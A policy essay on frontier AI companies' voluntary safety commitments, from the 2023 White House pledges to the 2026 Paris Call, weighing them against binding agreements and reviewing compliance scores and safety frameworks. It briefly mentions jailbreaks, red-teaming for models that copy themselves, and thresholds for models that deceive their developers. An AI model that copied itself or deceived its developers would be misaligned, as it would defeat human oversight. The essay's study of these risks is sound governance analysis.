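# Frontier AI developers in international safety processes, and how far their voluntary commitments can replace binding agreements

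## What the commitments are and how to judge them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Few companies fit this description. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are named most often, alongside xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a handful of Chinese companies such as Zhipu. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and tell the public what the models can and cannot do. These commitments are called voluntary because no law obliged the companies to make them and no court enforces them as such. Governments asked for most of them, several at international summits. A binding international agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates legal duties for the states that join it. How far the voluntary commitments can replace such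 an agreement depends on what exactly the companies promised and to whom, and both are hard to determine from a summit announcement.

The signatories change from text to text. In July 2023 the White House collected promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The list for the White House accord of September 2026 omits Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection and adds xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Some signatories are not frontier developers. Synthesia, which makes AI video avatars, and Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, both signed a declaration in Paris that November.

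### Why promises came before laws

Ee and O'Brien write that in the summer of 2023 US officials feared that malicious actors would use future models to plan cyberattacks or interfere with elections, and that China or another adversary would steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Congress had little to offer against either threat. Two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether AI could help somebody develop a biological weapon, but it would not have controlled the danger. The Biden administration could get seven companies to agree to voluntary commitments without a vote, and could postpone the hard questions. For example, the companies promised to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), but the text did not specify how the results should affect the decision to release a model.

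Binding agreements between states faced obstacles before AI. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) sets out the advantages of precise, binding obligations but observes that states and firms often prefer softer arrangements. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), such arrangements are common where governments contest the norms and worry about their sovereignty. AI has both problems. The White House official Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that remark and also cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who argues that the rest of the world has little leverage to force a conversation because companies build frontier systems in the United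 States and, to a small extent, in China. A treaty without the United States would therefore not cover most frontier developers.

In 2023, Ee and O'Brien thought it too early to tell whether voluntary commitments would lead to laws or replace them. Washington's record since then points more towards replacement. The September 2026 accord created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as industry self-regulation made official, in response to an alarming run of safety failures. The accord does, however, state that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and called it only "a start".

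### The order of events

| Date | Event | What companies agreed | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Promises by seven US companies | No intergovernmental text |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England | No joint pledge | The Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at first by sixteen companies | Separate statements by leaders and by ministers |
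| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | More companies had joined the Seoul commitments by the eve of the summit | A summit statement |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Commitments on usage data and under-represented languages | The Delhi Declaration |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | One short text, signed by six companies | President Trump signed alongside them |
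| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | One text shared with governments | The same text, signed by nine states |

Governments began the series of four summits that runs from Bletchley Park to New Delhi to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. The purpose had changed by New Delhi, which Perrigo found as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. The companies' commitments there did not overtly mention the earlier attempts to coordinate on risk. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The two White House texts and the Paris Call are not part of the series.

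### Attending, informing, promising and being bound

It is easy to run together four kinds of involvement that cost a company very different amounts.

Attendance is the least demanding commitment. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting that President Macron convened in November 2026, but the United States signed nothing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Earlier that year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind posed with Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi, and in the summer AI executives joined the G7 leaders at Évian, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts. Such meetings may well be useful, because executives hear what governments want and governments hear what is coming. But attending creates no obligation that a developer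 could later be accused of breaking.

Supplying information goes further, because a government learns something it could not easily have found out alone. A developer may let a government institute test a model before release, or contribute evidence to a scientific report. But a company that submits one model for testing has not agreed to submit the next one, or to take any particular action if the testers find a problem, unless it also promises to do so.

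Judging a commitment requires checking who made it and exactly what they promised. At the Seoul summit, the UK government announced, sixteen companies committed not to develop or deploy models at all, in the extreme case, if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. Twenty-seven nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither group set a common red line, since the companies did not promise to use a shared threshold and the governments did not promise to stop anything.

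A company is legally bound when it has a duty that a public authority can enforce and that continues even if the company no longer wants it. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may end up in court if it misled customers or investors, but the offence is then the deception. Treaties do not normally create legal duties for companies directly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, set precise and legally binding rules on substances that deplete the ozone layer, but its duties fell on states. A chemical manufacturer in Ohio was not a party and could not violate it.

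National law binds the manufacturer. Abbott and colleagues use a statute in which Congress caps emissions of a particular pollutant as a model of hard law. The cap binds US residents and has a plain meaning, an agency enforces it, and courts interpret it. An AI treaty would likewise have to bind OpenAI through American law and Zhipu through Chinese law. If a state joined a treaty that required such a law and then failed to pass one, the state, not its companies, would be in breach. A government can also legislate without a treaty, as the European Union did with its AI Act.

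### Obligation, precision and delegation

An agreement's strength depends only partly on its legal force. Abbott and colleagues, who are political scientists and international lawyers, grade agreements on three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. It ranges from unconditional duties in legal language, through duties with escape clauses, duties to "endeavor" to do something, and recommendations, to texts that expressly deny any intent to bind. Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. It ranges from rules that leave only narrow issues of interpretation to rules so vague that it is impossible to tell whether anybody complies. Delegation is the authority that the parties give outsiders to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It ranges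 from courts with binding jurisdiction to plain political bargaining.

The dimensions can vary independently, as these gradings from the article show:

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
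| Agenda 21, a UN plan on sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight in ranking such combinations, then delegation, then precision. Companies' voluntary commitments are low on obligation by definition, so they differ from one another mostly in delegation and precision.

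Precision and delegation affect each other. Domestic law can use vague rules because courts interpret them. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to work out what that means in each case. Such courts are scarce internationally, and Abbott and colleagues point out that vague rules are then usually interpreted by the actors they are supposed to govern. This applies at least as strongly to a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards and has no higher authority to decide what is appropriate. But high precision can also go with low delegation, according to *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later article that builds on the same scheme, because a rule that settles everything in advance leaves an outside body little to decide.

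A high grade does not prove that an agreement works. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance and how demanding the rules are out of their definition of legalization, so that researchers could ask separately whether legal form changes behaviour. In their example, if drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and take a "drive slowly" sign to mean ten less than usual, the vague sign slows traffic more than a limit of 55 would. They also decline to say that more legalization is generally better, since a softer arrangement may suit parties with diverse interests.

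Vague or non-binding texts can also become stricter over time. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but vague convention. States added precise rules two years later, and then a procedure for dealing with states that did not comply. Because the ozone regime was a treaty from the start, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a closer precedent for treating voluntary AI commitments as a first step. The declaration was explicitly aspirational, and governments later wrote many of its ideas into a binding covenant. But states made both the declaration and the covenant. A company's promise needs an extra step, because a government has to take it up before it can become law.

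### Five questions to ask of a promise

Abbott and colleagues wrote mainly about states, so their scheme needs some adapting before it is much use for judging a company's promise. Five plain questions cover most of what needs to be judged.

1. Who is covered? An obligation attaches only to those who accept it. A text that the most careful companies sign and their rivals do not may leave the larger part of the danger where it was.
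2. How exact is the promise? This is precision: could an outsider, looking at what a company did, say whether it kept its word? Sometimes outsiders cannot even start. In August 2026 leading developers met US officials at the White House, and the result was a new voluntary framework that the government kept private, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported.
3. Who checks? This is delegation. The company may check itself, hire an auditor, or answer to a body that it neither chose nor pays.
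4. What follows a breach? Obligation and delegation both bear on this. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation, and the injured state may pursue a claim or take proportionate countermeasures. After the breach of a non-binding text, the others can complain and apply political pressure.
5. Can a party leave or rewrite the promise? This belongs to obligation as well, and it is the question most easily forgotten on the day of signing.

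The Paris Call of November 2026 is a good test case because states and developers endorsed the same text. However, the published versions differ in who they list and slightly in wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone have joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appears. All the lists include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian version does not. With a treaty, an official depositary keeps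 the authentic text and the list of parties.

Some of the developers' commitments are more exact than others. The signatories commit to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment is fairly definite, although the text does not specify when a company must use the mechanisms. The commitment to support independent evaluation is more qualified, applying where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently does little independent evaluation could keep that promise without doing more. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards will be removed from openly available models. Stanciuc noted that the signatories set no shared risk limits.

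The declaration calls for oversight by national authorities and for credible, independent third-party evaluation, which is more than many such texts contain. But it does not appoint anyone to judge whether a signatory has kept its word, and it has no procedure for a breach. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

Companies can easily leave voluntary commitments, but states can leave treaties as well. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and many other treaties require only notice. These are weak constraints, but a departing government must at least take a formal step, and often give a reason, whereas a company can abandon the Paris Call without doing either.

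## The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility for the safety of their products. At the companies' request, the White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity. On 21 July the same four companies, joined by Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, announced eight voluntary commitments at the White House. That day's fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists twenty governments that the administration had consulted, including Britain, India, Japan and Nigeria but not China. None of the twenty governments signed the commitments.

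Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. By then Biden had issued an executive order on AI. The order built on the companies' promises, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

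The administration presented the promises as a prelude to law, not a substitute for it. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the July text, describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In September the White House called them a bridge to government action. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than the text on the day of signing and pledged support for regulation. James Steyer of the non-profit Common Sense Media told the reporters O'Brien and Miller that many tech companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges.

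### The eight promises

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What an outsider mostly cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside experts as well as staff, for weapons risks, hacking, tool use, self-copying and bias | Whether the company publishes an account of its tests | How hard the testers tried, and whether their findings affected the release |
| 2. Work towards sharing information on dangers with other companies and governments | Whether the company belongs to a forum for this | What it tells the others |
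| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Whether it has a published security policy | Whether the protections exist and work |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | The terms of the reward scheme | What the company does with the reports |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-made sound and images, for example with watermarks | Whether the marks are there and survive editing | Little |
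| 6. Publish each major new model's abilities, limits, and proper and improper uses | Whether the report exists and covers the listed topics | What the company left out |
| 7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Published research | How much priority the work really gets |
| 8. Use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI | Announced projects | Whether they would have happened anyway |

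Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a company that described in detail how it guards its weights would help thieves. But the third commitment addresses one of the main fears that led officials to seek the promises, and the public has to take most of it on trust.

A loosely worded promise may be worth little even if anybody can check it. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the signing, reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards, from their reward schemes, usually called bug bounties. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that such schemes arguably still complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the first commitment lists this risk. Meta replied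 that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. OpenAI reportedly put GPT-4o through its internal tests in a single week, which is hard to call a breach because the commitment sets no minimum amount of testing.

### Wording that limited the promises

Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the promises to red-team models and report on them did not apply to the leading models already in use.

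It is also unclear what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the promises cover every model stronger than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and there are now many of these. If it means the day of each release, the promises never cover a company that trails the leader. Under the second reading, Meta could have released a model far stronger than GPT-4 without having promised a safety report for it, as long as a rival had already released something stronger.

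The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares each new model with the company's own most advanced one. That made sense for the new signatories, several of which were far from the frontier. Under both the July and September versions, a company could release a smaller and cheaper model than its best one without triggering these duties, even if the model was easy to misuse. OpenAI's copy of the commitments, *Moving AI governance forward*, has the July wording.

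The September text is looser in other places. In July, companies promised to give significant attention to a list of dangers when red-teaming, but in the September version this applies only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Information sharing also had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The privacy condition is reasonable, but a company writes its own contracts and could in principle sign one that prevents it from sharing.

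Both versions let companies withhold the results of tests for dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Both set the standard for protection against insiders at whatever a company already does for its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security has a low standard to meet. Ee and O'Brien found two further gaps. The watermarking promise covers sound and images but not text, so it doesn't address written disinformation. The companies also agreed to release weights only when they intend to, but there is no rule for deciding when they should. Meta was already letting anybody download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant, and both approaches are consistent with the commitment.

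### Scoring the signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to check whether the companies kept their word. The researchers turned passages from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with between two and seven for each commitment. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Scoring 16 signatories on every indicator required 480 marks.

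On each indicator, a company scored one if its public documents gave enough evidence that it had taken the action in question, and zero otherwise. The researchers used only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports and safety policies, and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for others, which they then read themselves. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

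Two of the researchers scored every pair independently, giving a source and a quotation for each mark. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and all four researchers discussed the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but it would be an overstatement to call it strong. Roughly half of the final marks are ones, so two people marking at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments.

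In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 53.3% and a median of 50%. (The longer version has a mean of 52.3%.) OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. These six companies were then the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Nine other companies scored between about 37% and 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September.

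The averages for the separate commitments vary even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23%, depending on how Palantir is counted |

The red-teaming figure is surprisingly low, given that red-teaming is the first commitment on the list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks the commitment names. They were also the only two that received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they also had a commercial reason to do.

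The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights, with eleven companies at zero, while the detailed table gives 22.9%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because the table gives Palantir full marks by default, since the researchers did not regard it as a frontier developer, while the abstract apparently counts it as a zero. Without Palantir, the other fifteen companies average about 18%, so the finding of a low average still holds. Of those fifteen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each.

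### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but did not disclose it. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had promised to publish very little. Some may have had good security reasons not to disclose more, or lacked permission to reveal what they had shared with governments or other companies. The researchers still think it fair to judge such prominent public promises by public evidence, especially since companies say they favour transparency. They add that every indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping an attacker.

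I find this persuasive as a case for scoring disclosure, but it does not turn the scores into a measure of conduct.

Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero because it did not show which risks they covered. Anthropic lost a point on access to weights because its policy describes access controls without mentioning weights. Both companies may have lost points only because they left a sentence off their websites.

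The method is generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI got full marks for bug bounties based on a 2023 OpenAI document, although Transformer reported in 2024 that the company's scheme excluded problems with the models themselves. Companies that make no audio or image models got the watermarking points automatically, which explains much of the 92%. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from commitments that did not apply to it. Excluding those commitments would lower its score from 47% to 30% (7 out of 23).

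Membership of the Frontier Model Forum also earned points directly, since the researchers accepted it as evidence on two of the information-sharing indicators. Two points out of 30 are worth under seven percentage points, so this explains only a small part of the gap of about 34 percentage points between members and the other companies. A more likely explanation is that the members are large developers that have safety teams and regularly publish technical reports. Apple came last, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

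No score can show whether a company changed its behaviour because of the commitments. OpenAI might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to make this easier to find out, and propose three changes:

- Each commitment should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Commitments should suit the company, or its place in the supply chain, so that nobody asks a firm without models to guard its weights.
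- The public should be able to verify what companies did, for example through a report six months after signing that also explains what changed.

The second has a precedent in the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft duties suited to their different platforms. The third would probably do most to settle the doubt about zeros, because a company that had promised to report could no longer say it was free not to.

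### The Frontier Model Forum

The second commitment required companies to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the July signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. In October 2023 the forum appointed Chris Meserole as its first executive director, and its members and several philanthropic partners put more than $10 million into a fund for safety research, as The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* reported. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024.

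The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit with industry support, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Members must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. Much of the Forum's output is technical guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects including biological risk, AI agent security and the thresholds in companies' safety policies. Late in 2026 the Forum issued a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says the ratings depend on what a jailbreak unlocks and how easily people can find and use it.

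The Forum also has an agreement for members to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. It announced this agreement in March 2025, three months after the scoring study's cut-off. Members may have shared information less formally before then, but the study's points for membership now seem a little generous.

None of the publications on the Forum's list assesses whether a member has kept its promises. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies want a separate body to set standards. They would model it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them.

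### Whether the commitments still stand

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count. If only US federal law counts, that condition has not been met, and the commitments still apply by their own wording. If European law also counts, a company could argue that the commitments have already lapsed, at least in part.

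President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' commitments, so the voluntary promises outlasted the government action they were meant to lead to. But the officials who had asked for them were no longer in office. In 2023 the Biden administration had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", which was about as close as the arrangement came to enforcement. The White House pages are now archived and labeled as historical material, and the accord of September 2026 has a different list of signatories.

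The companies control most of what remains. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, and recommend that other companies do the same. Outsiders can check Anthropic's conduct against the page, but Anthropic decides what goes on it and could take it down.

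## The Seoul safety commitments of 2024

The White House commitments required companies to test their models but did not say what a company should do about a bad result. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which addressed this gap. Companies that signed promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, to publish that limit, and to hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below it.

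The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. As Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, they included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, so the group was more international than the one the White House had gathered. Four more companies joined later: the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, Nvidia, and Magic, which builds coding models. The UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

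### Eight promises and a deadline

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, groups eight numbered promises under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. It contains the five promises with the most substance:

1. Assess the risks of each frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
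2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, if no safeguards can achieve that, it must "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
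5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.

The second outcome is accountability, which here means assigning roles and resources inside the company. The third is transparency. Companies must publish how they carry out the other promises, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share more with their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to judge their compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders could apparently satisfy this promise by saying so.

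The signatories also affirmed eight "best practices", which are the White House promises in shorter form. By the Paris summit of February 2025, each had to show how it had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when a model becomes too dangerous.

The Seoul text is more exact than the White House text. An outsider can check whether a framework exists and whether it contains thresholds, and the Seoul text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is below them, so a company that sets a very high threshold may never have to stop.

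The thresholds should also align with "relevant international agreements" to which the company's home government is a party. This is one of the few places where a voluntary text prepares for a binding one, because the companies that signed have already accepted in principle that their own thresholds should follow any common limit states might agree on.

Two other passages give companies a good deal of discretion. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company that trails the leaders can argue that none of its models are covered. Because the science is evolving, companies may also change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", provided they publish their reasons.

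That second passage has two readings. On the broad reading, everything in the eight paragraphs counts as an approach, including the promise to stop, and a company may change any of it if it explains why. On the narrow reading, a company may change its methods as testing improves but must still stop if it cannot control the risk. The parenthesis supports the broad reading, while the stated reason, the state of the science, supports the narrow one. Most of the later disputes about broken promises depend on which reading is correct.

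### Who published a framework

No official body tracks compliance. The best record comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models and proposed safety frameworks of this kind in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, all well ahead of the deadline. By 14 March 2025, about a month after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve frameworks.

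| Position on METR's list, March and December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something else published | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

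At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore missed the deadline, if IBM's and Samsung's documents do not count. xAI had only a draft in March, which it later replaced with a finished version. The same six companies still had no framework in a copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from 6 December 2025. In March 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, still counted twelve signatories with frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that Zhipu had no published framework and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

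The Seoul commitments set no penalty for companies that break them. California and the European Union have since legally required some developers to write safety frameworks, which gives companies a stronger reason to do so than Seoul's voluntary commitments did.

### What the frameworks have in common

A company can publish a framework that leaves out most of what the Seoul text asks for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many contained each of nine elements:

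| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

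The Seoul text allows companies to define their thresholds by what a model can do. Most frameworks do so, because a company can test abilities more easily than it can estimate the probability of a disaster. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some also cover models that copy themselves, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive their developers.

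Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, and all twelve explained how they would update their policies. The central Seoul promise is to halt both development and deployment, but only six companies set conditions for halting both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere set conditions for neither. By METR's count, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia also lack capability thresholds, which makes it hard to see how their frameworks satisfy the second promise.

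Even these counts are generous, because METR recorded only whether an element was present, not how good it was. METR credits xAI with thresholds, but xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere's framework concentrates on dangers such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are mostly not the severe risks that the summit was about. Meta clearly promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. However, its thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already do the same thing, Meta's arguably would not meet the threshold.

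### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is a useful example because it is detailed and Anthropic has had to apply it. A model crosses one of its thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The policy compares this with what the same people could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023.

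Anthropic first checks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if its performance in risky fields has improved as much as it would from four times the training compute, or if six months of better techniques have accumulated since that test. If neither applies, no further testing is necessary.

Otherwise the model goes through a comprehensive assessment. Staff work out how an attacker would most likely use it. They then test a version without the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, since an attacker might get round that training or steal the model. They also give it the tools and extra training a realistic attacker could provide, and forecast how much it might improve before the next assessment.

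Anthropic treats a model as having crossed the threshold if it cannot make a good case that the model is well below it, even if it has not shown that the model is dangerous. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and send it to the board.

Crossing this threshold triggers a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For deployment, Anthropic must show through red-teaming that the public model is highly unlikely to give attackers consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. For security, it must protect the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not against a state that targets Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected this to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related work.

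If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic can use temporary measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those fail, it must withdraw the model, or delete the weights if security is the problem. It must also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard is in place.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was hard to tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Without the rule about the burden of proof, Anthropic could have waited for certainty before acting.

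A standard that a company writes for itself also calls for caution, because the company can narrow it. Version 2.2 took effect in the same month that the ASL-3 standard began to apply, and its one substantive change was that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that a widespread jailbreak was the more likely route for this threat, and it may well be right.

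Anthropic has at least reported some of its own lapses. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, according to its page of updates. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

### Grading the frameworks

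The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies twice a year. For its July 2026 index, it gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades. One of the six areas, safety frameworks, covers how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

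| Company | Seoul signatory? | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Zhipu | Yes | D− | D− |
| Alibaba | No | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |

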